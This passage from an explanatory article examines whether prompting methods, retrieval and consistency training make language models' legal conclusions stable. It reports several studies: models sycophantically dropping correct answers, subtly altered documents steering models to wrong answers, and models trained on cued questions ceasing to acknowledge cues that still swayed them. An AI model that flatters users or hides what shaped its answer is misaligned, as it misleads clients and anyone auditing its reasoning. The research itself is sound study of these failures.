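A fixed order can steady a conclusion only if the conclusion depends on the analysis. An example in a 2023 paper by Yu and colleagues shows how that condition can fail. Article 509 of the Japanese Civil Code restricts set-off, the cancelling of one debt against another. A person who owes compensation for an injury generally may not set that debt off against money the victim owes her. The exam statement correctly said that a creditor who injures her debtor may not use her claim in this way.

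Given the IRAC prompt, GPT-3.5 opened with "False". It then restated the article, applied it to the facts, and concluded that the creditor may not assert a set-off, which is the statement it had called false. The model generates text in order, so the analysis came too late to affect its opening answer. The prompt ended with "True or False?", which may have led the model to answer immediately.

Putting the conclusion last removes this fault, and some evidence suggests that writing an explanation first makes verdicts more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested models that compare and score answers to general questions. When the researchers told the models to skip the explanation and give only a verdict, consistency worsened across much of the test. This suggests that the written reasoning helps keep verdicts consistent, although a model may still favor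 one side before it starts writing and then produce an analysis that fits.

A stricter design separates the analysis from the decision. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes a test in which a model lists the evidence for and against a claim, without being allowed to give a verdict, and a fresh call then decides from that list. This roughly halved the rate at which models took a side when the evidence conflicted, though one of the four models did not improve. The extra step also led GPT-5.6 Terra to wrongly report a conflict in 20% of cases with one-sided evidence, up from 9%. A legal prompt that always requires the best argument for each party might likewise make clear cases look doubtful.

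None of the IRAC tests had a user object to the answer, and IRAC has no step for handling an objection. Other sequences of steps can address objections directly. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) gave models contested yes-or-no questions outside law and had them work out what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This brought the effect of the user's suggestion close to zero for most of the six models tested.

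### Prescribing how to read the rule

If runs diverge at the application step, a more specific instruction about how to read the rule might keep them consistent. Courts have such instructions, called canons of interpretation. Some favour the narrow meaning of the words, and others a broader reading that serves the rule's purpose.

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, tested twelve interpretive strategies modelled on legal theories and canons. Their rules were not statutes but principles adapted from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, such as a duty to "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". Five open models judged whether the replies in 5,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy:

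D = −(the sum of P(y) × log₂ P(y) over the possible verdicts y),

where P(y) is the share of models that give verdict y. If all five models agree, D is 0. A 4-to-1 split gives 0.72 and a 3-to-2 split 0.97.

On the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, entropy across models' verdicts was highest or nearly highest when the prompt named no strategy. Many strategies reduced disagreement about the rule to minimize assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the duty to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". The measure compares different models, so it does not show whether a single model would repeat its own verdict more often when given a strategy.

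Narrowing the set of permitted strategies can raise entropy, although He et al. argue that in theory it can only lower it or leave it unchanged. If nine of ten permitted readings lead to "complies" and one to "violates", entropy is 0.47. Permitting only the dissenting reading and one of the other nine raises it to 1. A single canon can also create disagreement if the models understand it differently. Not every strategy reduced disagreement in He et al.'s experiments, which fits these objections better than it fits their theory.

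The choice of canon can also change the outcome. In some of the conversations, the same model reached opposite verdicts under the narrow and broad readings. If two law firms prescribed different canons, their models' conclusions could therefore diverge more, just as they can with different prompt templates.

He and colleagues also had a model rewrite vague rules. The model changed a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty into a duty not to "promote or condone" them, and average entropy across the twelve strategies fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the people who reviewed the change saw no substantial shift in meaning, but a lawyer would, because a reply that says nothing about torture satisfies the new rule and arguably breaks the old one. Someone drafting a contract could use this method to find and fix wording that readers will dispute, but a judge has to apply the statute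 as it stands.

### Turning the rule into a program

Another way to constrain the application step is to translate the rule into a formal language and use ordinary software to derive the conclusion. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes a system by Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme that extracts structured information from legal text and passes it to a reasoner written in Prolog, a logic programming language. Their earlier work on tax statutes extracted details such as people, dates and dollar amounts.

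A program can add the claims and compare the total with the $75,000 threshold identically every time, but the result depends on which claims it adds. Suppose two plaintiffs each claim $44,000 from the same defendant. If the program adds up each plaintiff's claims separately, neither reaches the threshold. If it adds all the claims against the defendant, the total is $88,000 and the requirement is met. The one-sentence rule in LegalBench does not specify which total to use, so two translations of the rule into code could give opposite results.

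Translation therefore moves the instability to an earlier stage, where it is easier to manage. A lawyer can check the program once and reuse it in every later case, whereas a model that rereads the rule each time may interpret it differently. The program still needs the facts of each new case, and accuracy in Holzenberger and Van Durme's system depended on how well the first stage extracted them. If the rule depends on whether someone acted reasonably, a person or a model has to give the program a yes or no on that point. *Can ChatGPT Perform Reasoning Using the IRAC Method in Analyzing Legal Scenarios* also objects that the earlier system does not carry over to other areas of law and that lawyers find Prolog hard to read.

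### Vague standards do not always split the models

A recent experiment shows that vague standards need not make conclusions unstable, although these examples suggest that they do. In *Silicon Formalism*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-5 a case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. After a car accident, the judge must choose between Kansas law, which limits damages for pain and suffering to $250,000, and Nebraska law, which has no limit. In some versions, a rule makes the choice depend only on where the accident happened. In others, a looser standard tells the judge to choose whichever state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute.

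GPT-5 always chose the law that the study's designers counted as correct, under both the rule and the standard, while the judges did so 52% of the time. The standard therefore caused no flips in GPT-5's answers. But this standard left little open, because the designers built the case so that precedent pointed to the state where both parties lived, and they included the relevant authorities in the file. Posner and Saran add that the judges who chose differently may have been using the discretion that a standard allows, in which case their answers were not errors.

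Models can also agree when the criteria don't settle the answer. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three examiners and 26 models grade the same 15 essays from a mock Thai bar exam, using the official grading rules and a model answer. On ten essays, the rules settled how to grade, and all 29 graders gave similar marks. The other five concerned a company director's authority. Some candidates reached the right result without citing the section that decides the matter, and the grading rules don't specify how many marks to deduct for that omission.

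One examiner gave such essays 1 or 2 points out of 10, and the other two gave 6 to 8. Of the 26 models, 22 graded in or near the higher range, and none consistently graded as strictly as the first examiner. The fixed criteria did not specify how to grade these essays, yet most of the models handled them the same way. A candidate could not tell from the models' agreement that a qualified examiner might fail the essay.

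Fixed steps are more useful for locating instability than for removing it. Suppose a lawyer runs Dustin's case 20 times with the elements listed separately. If the answer is always that he does not live in Oregon and does have contacts there, but the runs split 14 to 6 on whether the claim arises out of those contacts, she can focus on that question and look for a decision on how closely a claim must relate to a defendant's business in the state.

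## Does supplying the statutes and cases steady the answer?

If the lawyer in Dustin's case finds an Oregon decision on how closely a claim must relate to a defendant's business, she can paste it into the prompt so that every later run uses the same authority. Retrieval automates this step by searching a collection of statutes, cases or other documents and adding what it finds to the prompt. Companies that sell legal research tools have promoted retrieval mainly as a way to prevent invented citations. It could also make conclusions steadier, because answers have less room to differ when the rule is in the prompt than when the model has to recall it from training.

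### How the search works

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, an early test of commercial legal research tools, compare retrieval to an open-book exam. A typical system works like this:

1. In advance, software converts each passage in the collection into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way and ranks the passages by how close their numbers are to the question's.
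3. It places the top few passages, perhaps ten, in the prompt with the question.
4. The model writes its answer from those passages and from what it learned in training.

A search can retrieve passages that resemble the question but are irrelevant to it. Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, and the tool relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. They also gave a Thomson Reuters tool a bar exam question about a motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The tool retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the answer depended on negligence law. A lawyer following IRAC identifies the issue before looking for the rule, but this kind of search runs before the model has analyzed the question.

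### Variation that comes from the search

An identical query to an unchanged collection should return identical passages. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026), a study of general-knowledge questions, ran its searches twice and got the same documents in the same order. But in some newer systems the model writes its own queries and decides when to stop searching, so chance affects the search as well as the answer. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) tested such a system at a company. The system found the right source in at least one run for 69.4% of questions, but in every run for only 50.9%. Differences in how the model planned its searches were the main cause of inconsistency. Repeated runs still usually conveyed the same answer, so a missing source does not always change the conclusion.

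Rewording the question changes the numbers that represent it, and therefore the ranking of passages. If the controlling case ranks tenth for one wording and eleventh for another, a system that keeps ten passages will show it to the model only for the first wording. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) separates this effect from the model's own sensitivity to wording by testing paraphrases twice, once with a fresh search and once with the documents held fixed. For a small Qwen model, accuracy stayed about the same in both conditions. This is mildly reassuring, though individual answers can change even when average accuracy does not.

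Upgrading the search software can also lose sources. *RAGFlip* (2026) replaced a keyword search with each of three newer methods, keeping the top ten passages. On one set of general questions, each newer method failed to find support for 125 to 156 questions where the keyword search had found support.

*Same Agent, Different Answers* measured how much the document collection affects a model's answers. It used four versions of the collection and sent each question to a model twice with each version. Suppose two answers disagree 8% of the time when they are based on the same documents and 20% of the time when they are based on different collections. Only the extra 12 points can be due to the difference in collections. A law firm could use the same design to find out whether a new database changes its advice.

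The mix of documents also affects the answer. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave models documents that all contradicted their original answers, with random sampling switched off. Distinct documents changed 63.7% of a Gemini 2.5 model's answers, while paraphrases of a single document changed 75.6%. The other models showed the same pattern. A search that returns one judgment and four newsletters about it might therefore sway a model more than five separate judgments would, although the newsletters add no legal authority.

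### Old law and new law

*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that the law in force when the relevant events happened generally governs them, even if the statute has since changed. The paper notes exceptions, such as when a newer provision fills a gap or better protects someone's rights.

Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote 312 questions on German statutes to test this in *Asking For An Old Friend*. In one, set in February 2025, a tenant objects by email to the termination of his lease. The German Civil Code required a signed letter for this until 1 January 2025, when email became sufficient, so a model with outdated knowledge will get the question wrong. In another, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful because the police did not get this power until an amendment that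 August, so a model that defaults to the latest text will get the question wrong.

Without sources, the models did very badly on amendments that came after their training. Accuracy improved on every type of question when the system first extracted the date of the facts and then searched only the versions of the law in force on that date. Web search helped less reliably and often led the models to apply newer law to older events. Part of the reason may be that models favor passages that look newer. In an experiment described by Prior and colleagues, other researchers added invented publication dates to passages without changing their content, and a model ranked the apparently newer ones higher.

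Searching old legal advice is risky for the opposite reason. According to *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026), a third of the answers in one Vietnamese question-and-answer collection now cite a law no longer in force. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which outdated documents led models to change answers they had originally got right. Stating explicitly when the old evidence stopped applying helped the larger models.

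### Questions that a source settles

Giving the model the right version of the Civil Code settles the tenant's question, because an email either meets the requirement or does not. In the Colorado records case, however, the models split almost evenly even though Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's summary named leading precedents for both sides. The full text of those precedents might shift the balance, but it would not define how much restriction is "necessary". Magesh and colleagues likewise note that for novel questions, there may be no set of documents that gives a definite answer.

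Retrieval can make a settled question look open. When Magesh and colleagues asked which standard of causation applies to certain retaliation claims in the Eleventh Circuit, Lexis+ AI answered that the court had not definitively ruled. The tool cited the court's controlling decision alongside older lower-court rulings, as if they carried equal weight.

Supplying the statutes and cases can also make an open question look settled. If the search returns only decisions that favour advertisers, the model may find for the advertisers in all 20 runs. The lawyer would see a stability of 100% and have no sign that other decisions went against advertisers.

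### Correct and altered documents on EU law

Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on how much supplied law controls a model's conclusion, in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*. They took 880 pairs of linked EU acts from 1953 to 2025 and had a Gemini model write 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one act affects the other. The questions cover seven relationships in equal numbers, such as one act repealing, correcting or extending another. Each question has one correct answer and three wrong ones, and three other AI models checked a sample of 100 questions.

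Seven models answered at temperature 1.0 under three conditions: from memory, with the correct text of both acts, and with subtly altered texts. The alterations changed dates, scope or the relationship between provisions so that the text pointed toward a wrong option without stating it.

| Model | From memory | Correct documents | Altered documents | Citation Sycophancy Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
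| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% | 17.4% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 46.9% |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% | 13.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 2.9% |

The large gain in accuracy from correct documents implies a gain in stability, though the researchers did not measure stability. If two runs each get 97.5% of the questions right, they can disagree on at most 5%, because at least one must be wrong wherever they differ. Two runs from memory, each 70.5% right, could disagree on up to 59%. Gemini's scores also imply that between 27% and 32% of its answers changed between memory and the correct documents, nearly all of them from wrong to right. Some of those changes may be due to chance, since the temperature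 was 1.0.

When given altered documents, six of the seven models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The documents led them to particular wrong answers rather than just confusing them. Gemini answered at least 56.5% of all questions correctly from memory but incorrectly with the altered documents.

Molfetta and colleagues summarize this with their Citation Sycophancy Index. If KG is accuracy with the correct documents and KC is accuracy with the altered ones,

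CSI = 1 − (KG − KC) ÷ (1 − KC).

For GPT-OSS 120B, the index is 1 − (0.925 − 0.134) ÷ (1 − 0.134) = 0.0866, or 8.66%. Despite the index's name, a lower value means less resistance to altered documents. The formula simplifies to (1 − KG) ÷ (1 − KC), so a model's score rises if it makes more mistakes with the correct documents. If GPT-OSS 120B had scored 68.0% with the correct documents, as Llama did, its index would be 37.0% even if it handled altered documents no better.

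The paper concludes that larger models resist misleading documents less. The table gives little support for this within any one family. The larger Qwen model did slightly better with altered documents than the smaller one, and the two GPT-OSS models differ by 0.3 points, although one has six times as many parameters. The paper also describes the problem as worst in law, but with altered documents, four of the seven models scored even lower on the medical comparison questions than on the legal ones. Only the two GPT-OSS models did much better in medicine, scoring above 50%.

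### Was it sycophancy?

Calling these errors sycophancy is harder to justify, because no user had expressed a preference and the wording of a regulation is normally a good reason to change one's mind about what it requires. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which rules governed catches of saithe and herring on 30 December 1983. A new regulation actually covered saithe but left herring under an earlier one. The altered version applies the new regulation to "all fishing voyages" completed after its publication, includes a statement that it "replaces all temporary arrangements", and moves the herring provisions elsewhere. A lawyer who had only this text could reasonably conclude that the new regulation governed both fish, but that answer is marked wrong in the test.

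In the researchers' favour, the prompt allowed the models to discount the documents. It told them to use the texts when "relevant and reliable" and to watch for misleading details. Also, with only 20% of the context altered, GPT-OSS 20B scored 35.7%, well below its 53.9% from memory, even though a careful reader might have noticed that the altered passages conflicted with the rest of the text. But those passages may have been the ones that decided the question.

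The models had little besides memory to check the documents against, and a model cannot tell a forged amendment from a real one by memory alone. A model trained before 2025 might remember that the German tenant's objection needs a signed letter. If it rejects any text that contradicts its memory, it will reject both the forged fishing regulation and the genuine change to the Civil Code. Deferring to the supplied text is usually the better policy, provided that someone has verified its source. The experiment shows that whoever supplies the documents largely controls the conclusion.

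### When the sources cover only part of the question

A search may find the law on two parts of a question but nothing on the third. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026), a small pilot on UK immigration, university admissions and software tools, tested how models handle such gaps. One question asked whether a visa applicant must pay the health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether the applicant's family is covered. The supplied material answered one, two or all three parts. The pilot included 30 cases of this kind, and each model answered every case five times.

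Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts of questions that the supplied material did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. Mohammadi then added an instruction to answer only from the material and to say when it did not cover part of a question. The rates fell to 0% and 6%, though Llama began withholding answers to 7% of the covered parts. The instruction should also make answers more stable, because a consistent "not covered" replaces answers drawn from memory. Claude's responses to the uncovered parts were almost completely uniform, since even a second, stricter AI grader found unsupported claims about only 2% of them.

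The remaining errors were mostly exaggerations of the material. For example, "Most programmes require 6.5" became an unqualified statement that the required English score is 6.5. In a legal conclusion, the difference between "most" and "all" can decide whether an applicant qualifies. The first grader found unsupported additions of this kind in 2% of Claude's answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's, while the stricter grader found them in 17% and 19%. Mohammadi wrote the cases and did the human grading alone, so all these rates are rough.

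Supplying the material did not guarantee the same answer from day to day, either. In earlier tests at temperature 0, nine of ten runs of one case agreed, but when Mohammadi ran the case three more times six days later, every run gave the opposite answer. If each run had still had a 90% chance of giving the original answer, the probability of three reversals in a row would have been 0.1%. Ten runs on one afternoon can therefore give a false impression of stability. Mohammadi does not identify the cause, and because this case was singled out, it does not show how common such reversals are.

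### Tests of legal research tools

In 2024, Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three commercial tools that use retrieval. Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research about 42%, and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI about 20%, a low score due mostly to incomplete answers. Between 17% and 33% of the tools' responses contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim, a lower rate than GPT-4's without retrieval. Poor searching contributed to 47% of these faulty answers from Lexis+ AI, while errors in reasoning contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, so fetching better documents would have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw.

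Those figures are out of date. The study predates both companies' newer products, Protégé and CoCounsel, according to *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?*, an article on the legal research website LLRX. In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), three specialist tools and ChatGPT with web search answered 200 US legal research questions from law firms. The specialist tools averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored six points higher for the quality of their cited sources. All four scored higher overall than a group of lawyers working without generative AI. Neither LexisNexis nor Westlaw took part. Vals AI submitted each question to each product at least three times to reduce variation, but its report does not give the share of questions on which the answers differed.

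Nobody appears to have published a measure of how often a model's legal answers change when retrieval is added. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, comparing two ways of searching in Lexis+ AI. It used 24 yes-or-no questions about whether each of eight states excludes three groups from unemployment insurance: elected officials, members of the National Guard and people in policymaking jobs. Twelve of the 24 answers changed when the search covered three states at a time instead of all 50. Accuracy rose from 66% to 83%, which means that the narrower search corrected eight answers and made four right ones wrong. The paper does not mention repeating identical searches, so some of the changes may be run-to-run variation.

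Westlaw's survey tool gave the same answers in both modes. But it answered "true" to all 24 questions, and seven of those answers were wrong.

On the full set of 1,647 questions about state unemployment law, Westlaw's tool scored 58% and Lexis+ AI scored 64%. STARA, a research system that some of the same researchers helped build, scored 83%. The reference answers came from a US Department of Labor compilation that turned out to have many omissions. Of the 181 laws that STARA seemed to have wrongly reported, 135 did exist, and correcting for this raised its score to 92%. Afane and colleagues did not recheck all the commercial tools' answers, but in a sample of 47 apparent false positives from Westlaw, only five proved correct. Westlaw's 300-character limit on questions had also forced them to cut most of the context.

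### Checking the sources

Some of these errors can be prevented before the model writes anything. Software can compare a provision's dates with the date of the facts, as Prior and colleagues' system did, and it will apply the same filter every time. But the software needs more than the statute's current text. Michigan's code still contains a formula for benefit years that began before October 2000, and STARA reported it as a method the state uses. A court can also change what a provision means without changing its text. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) recommends recording such decisions as dated events in the provision's history, and keeping the date a rule took effect separate from the date it entered the official record. Dates can matter for non-legal sources too. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) points out that a court judging a doctor's negligence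 may need the medical knowledge available at the time of treatment, which the newest textbook may not reflect.

Jurisdiction is also easy to record and filter, but rank takes more care. The US Supreme Court outranks a state supreme court on federal law, yet Westlaw's tool reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision. In another answer, it attributed a three-judge panel's ruling to the full Ninth Circuit, which had actually overruled it. A system that records each case's court and later history can catch both mistakes. Hiding overruled cases from the citations is not enough, because Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool repeated propositions from overruled cases without citing them, which made the errors harder to detect.

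Finally, someone has to read the source to check whether it supports the claim. STARA cited a real Michigan statute for the power to deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, but the statute only authorizes sharing information. A second model can check first, though it may miss subtle exaggerations. In Mohammadi's last round of checks, one AI grader agreed with the human grader on only 20 of 30 parts, and the other on 22.

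A lawyer who has checked the sources can save them with the question and use the same set for all 20 runs. If the answers still differ, the search is not the cause. Before fixing the set, she should repeat the search with a few different wordings in case the first one missed a controlling decision. She should search again whenever the law changes.

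## Can a model be trained to be consistent?

Consistency training changes the model itself, whereas the remedies so far change the prompt, the software or the way someone counts the answers. It is a kind of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples) that rewards the model for giving the same conclusion to inputs that deserve the same treatment. On the question that split 14 to 6, training might raise the model's preference for party 2 from 70% to 95%, which would cut the chance that two lawyers get opposite answers from 42% to just under 10%. But training might equally produce a 95% preference for party 1, and the two lawyers would agree just as often.

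Training adjusts a model either to lower a loss, which measures how far the model's output is from a target, or to raise a score called a reward. Researchers have mainly used one of three targets: the model's answers to other wordings of the question, its own majority answer, or the answer it gave before someone added a biasing cue.

### Matching answers across wordings

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the general objective as a loss over pairs of related inputs:

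loss = average of d(output for version 1, output for version 2),

where d measures how different the two outputs are. Suppose a model gives party 2 a probability of 80% under one wording and 40% under another, and d is the squared difference. The loss is 0.4², or 0.16. It falls to zero if both probabilities become 90%, but also if both become 10%, because nothing in the formula refers to the correct answer.

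One safeguard is to train on the correct answer to every wording, so that the loss is −log p(correct answer | wording). *Hallucination-R1* (2026) applies this to Qwen3-8B, using paraphrases chosen to be hard for a model, and counts a question as robustly answered only if the model gets every paraphrase right. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) instead trains two smaller Llama models on GPT-4's answers to paraphrased questions. This requires no answer key, but the smaller models can also learn GPT-4's mistakes.

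In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trained models to check their own answers against a paraphrase. Each training example contained a question and a reworded version. The model had to restate the question, write a paraphrase with the same meaning, and verify that it would choose the same option. Choi tested three small models on general-knowledge and mathematics questions, with three wordings of each question. The last two columns show Choi's consistency score converted into the average standard deviation of accuracy across the wordings, in percentage points, so lower values mean steadier accuracy.

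| Model and subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general | 78.1% | 79.8% | 22.0 | 16.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 73.8% | 68.5% | 26.4 | 20.1 |
| Mistral-7B, general | 69.7% | 73.5% | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 34.4% | 40.5% | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, general | 80.2% | 82.1% | 13.9 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 94.2% | 95.1% | 4.5 | 3.5 |

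Answers became both steadier and more accurate in four of the six comparisons. The other two were in mathematics, where Llama became steadier but less accurate, and Mistral became more accurate but less steady. Llama's gains in steadiness may also be inflated. Choi kept only questions on which Llama had been inconsistent, so almost any retraining would probably have made it look steadier.

A reward can also measure the wrong kind of sameness. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, asked a one-billion-parameter Llama model for job and investment advice in versions that differed only in the user's gender. Group relative policy optimization generates several responses, scores each one, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The score was

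reward = α × H + β × F, with α + β = 1,

where H is the entropy of the response, a measure of how varied its symbols are, and F is higher when the male and female versions have similar entropy. Average entropy for job advice was 4.56 for men and 4.62 for women before training, and 4.56 for both afterwards. The original gap was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.07), and so was the gap for investment advice.

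The larger problem is that entropy does not measure what the response concludes. "Party 1 owes party 2" and "party 2 owes party 1" contain the same symbols in a different order, so the two answers would receive the maximum consistency score. A legal version of this reward would have to compare the conclusions extracted from the responses.

### Matching the model's own majority answer

Majority voting at answer time leaves the model as it was, so each new question needs a new vote. Training on the majority answer builds the result of the vote into the model. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, put each question to a model in V wordings and take the answer that more than half of them produce. The main part of their loss is

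loss = (λ ÷ V) × the sum, over all wordings, of −log p(majority answer | wording),

where λ sets the strength of the training. If no answer has more than half the votes, the loss is zero and the question teaches the model nothing. A second part of the loss pulls the less confident wordings toward the most confident ones that chose the majority answer.

This training can make an error permanent. Suppose party 1 should win, but the model gives party 2 a probability of 90% under wording A and 60% under wording B. Both wordings favour party 2, so party 2 becomes the target. With λ set to 1 and natural logarithms, the loss is (0.105 + 0.511) ÷ 2, or 0.31, and it reaches zero only when both probabilities are 100%. Before training, a lawyer who used wording B 20 times would have seen about 12 answers for party 2 and 8 for party 1, and might have looked further. After successful training, she would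 see all 20 for party 2. Another round of the same training would reinforce the error, because every vote now goes to party 2.

If wording B had favoured party 1 by 60% to 40%, there would have been no majority, so Hejabi and colleagues' method would skip the question and the model's answers to the two wordings would still disagree. An older method, swarm distillation, pulls the model's answer to every wording toward the average across all of them. Here that average is 65% for party 2, so training would overturn the correct answer the model had been giving to wording B.

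Hejabi and colleagues tested their method on 11 sets of classification questions, none of them legal, with 4 to 15 wordings each. For Qwen2.5-3B, the chance that two wordings of a question gave the same answer rose from 66.9% to 78.5% on average. The average F1 score, which penalizes both false positives and missed cases, rose from 47.5 to 56.5 out of 100. The majority loss alone raised agreement by 11.7 points and F1 by 8.4, about as much as the full method. Swarm distillation slightly lowered agreement.

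The majority answer was a poor guide on some datasets, which the averages don't show. In one of these, WiC, the model must decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, so it is the closest of the 11 to a dispute over the meaning of a contract. Agreement between wordings rose from 85.0% to 87.0% on WiC, while F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0. On two other datasets, agreement also rose but F1 hardly changed. Training on the majority answer helps where that answer is usually right, and checking this requires an answer key.

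### Matching the answer given before a cue

The third target addresses sycophancy. In an early attempt, *Ask Again, Then Fail* (2023), Xie, Wang and colleagues showed that chat models often abandoned correct answers when a user questioned them, and they trained an open model to keep its correct judgments. That requires questions with known answers. Bias-augmented consistency training does without them by using the model's own earlier response:

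1. Ask the plain question and save the model's response, y.
2. Add a cue to the question, such as a remark that the user prefers option A.
3. Train the model to give response y to the question with the cue.

The loss is −log p(y | question with cue). Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this at Google DeepMind with a second method, activation consistency training. It works on the activations, the numbers that a model computes internally while reading a prompt:

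loss = average squared distance between the activations for the cued question and those for the plain question.

The average covers only the final stretch of text that the two prompts share.

Both methods reduced sycophancy on multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. After bias-augmented training, Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's answer in 79.5% of cases, up from 67.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 89.2%, up from 86.0%. Accuracy on questions without a suggested answer changed by less than two percentage points for all five models tested. Training on the model's own responses mattered for accuracy. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on old responses from GPT-3.5 instead, its accuracy on questions without a suggested answer fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

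The method relies on the model's first answer being worth keeping. If a model gets 90% of plain questions right, its wrong answers to the other 10% also become training targets, and it learns to stick to them. Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested what happens when the original behaviour is bad. They first made open models sycophantic by training them on arithmetic questions in which the user was always right, until the models also confirmed users' wrong answers. Then they applied seven consistency methods. Sycophancy fell in only 25% of 174 runs. It rose by an average of 10.0 percentage points with bias-augmented training and 18.8 points with activation training.

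These results are compatible with those of Irpan and colleagues, whose models mostly gave sound answers to the plain questions. Africa and Mani also found that the damage depended on the starting model. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It barely changed in instruction-tuned Llama models. Lawyers use instruction-tuned models, so the main danger is for developers who apply consistency training before instruction tuning.

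A further drawback of copying a whole response is that the model learns not to mention the cue, because the saved response never mentions it. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* that when a cue still swayed the answer after bias-augmented training, the models acknowledged it much less often than before. A legal analysis from such a model could favour the client because of the client's stated preference and give no sign of it, which would mislead anyone who audits the reasoning.

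Imran and colleagues' alternative matches only how often the model follows the cue. Let p be the share of responses to the cued question that choose the suggested answer, and q the share that choose it without the cue. For each response, let t be 1 if it chooses the suggested answer and 0 if it does not. Then

reward = −(p − q) × (t − p).

If p is 40% and q is 5%, a response that follows the cue earns −0.21 and one that resists it earns +0.14. When p equals q, every response earns zero. The reward doesn't depend on the rest of the text, so the model can still say that the user has a preference. On cues outside the training set, the method reduced cue-following at least as much as bias-augmented training did, and the models mostly kept acknowledging the cue. The method needed only 64 training questions, but 256 sampled responses for each.

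### Training on legal material

None of these experiments used legal disputes. The closest legal evidence comes from ordinary fine-tuning. In *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026) trained six small models on 1,728 examples, each pairing a question with the section of Bangladeshi law that answers it. They then tested the models on 199 questions from the Bangladesh Bar Council's exams, in Bangla and English, with all four orders of the answer options.

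For the smallest Llama model, training raised accuracy with one fixed order by only 1.8 points, from about 41%. But the share of questions it got right in all four orders rose from 9% to 24%, averaged over the two languages. (The fixed-order figure comes from one training run and the four-order figure from three.) Most of the benefit was therefore that correct answers changed less often when the order changed, which an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown.

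The strongest models did not benefit in the same way. On 150 further questions, with the governing section in the prompt, the share Gemma-4-E2B answered correctly in all four orders fell from 84.7% to 78.7%. Qwen3.5-4B's share fell from 94.0% to 91.1%, which could be chance, but without any law in the prompt it fell more clearly, from 76.7% to 69.1%. Training changed how the models chose among options more than how they used the law, and it did not make any of them detectably more reliant on the governing section.

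Other legal studies either measure consistency or train a model, but don't do both. In *The Lawyer That Never Thinks*, Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025) put bar exam questions to six models 12 times each over 30 days. In one question, the police ask a murder suspect's aunt where they might find firearms, and she fetches a pistol. GPT-4 first gave the exam key's answer, that the pistol was admissible because a private citizen obtained it. On another attempt, it answered that the aunt had acted as an agent of the police. Alsagheer and colleagues propose lowering a model's reward when it contradicts itself on a legal question, but they did not test this. They suggest choosing the best response by comparing responses with expert answers or with the model's earlier ones, though only the expert answers would protect against repeating an early mistake.

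*Can Large Language Models Predict the Outcome of Judicial Decisions?* (2025) reports that fine-tuned Llama models did better across 75 differently worded instructions. However, the comparison measures how closely the models' output resembles a reference text. It does not test whether the predicted outcome for the same case changes with the instruction.

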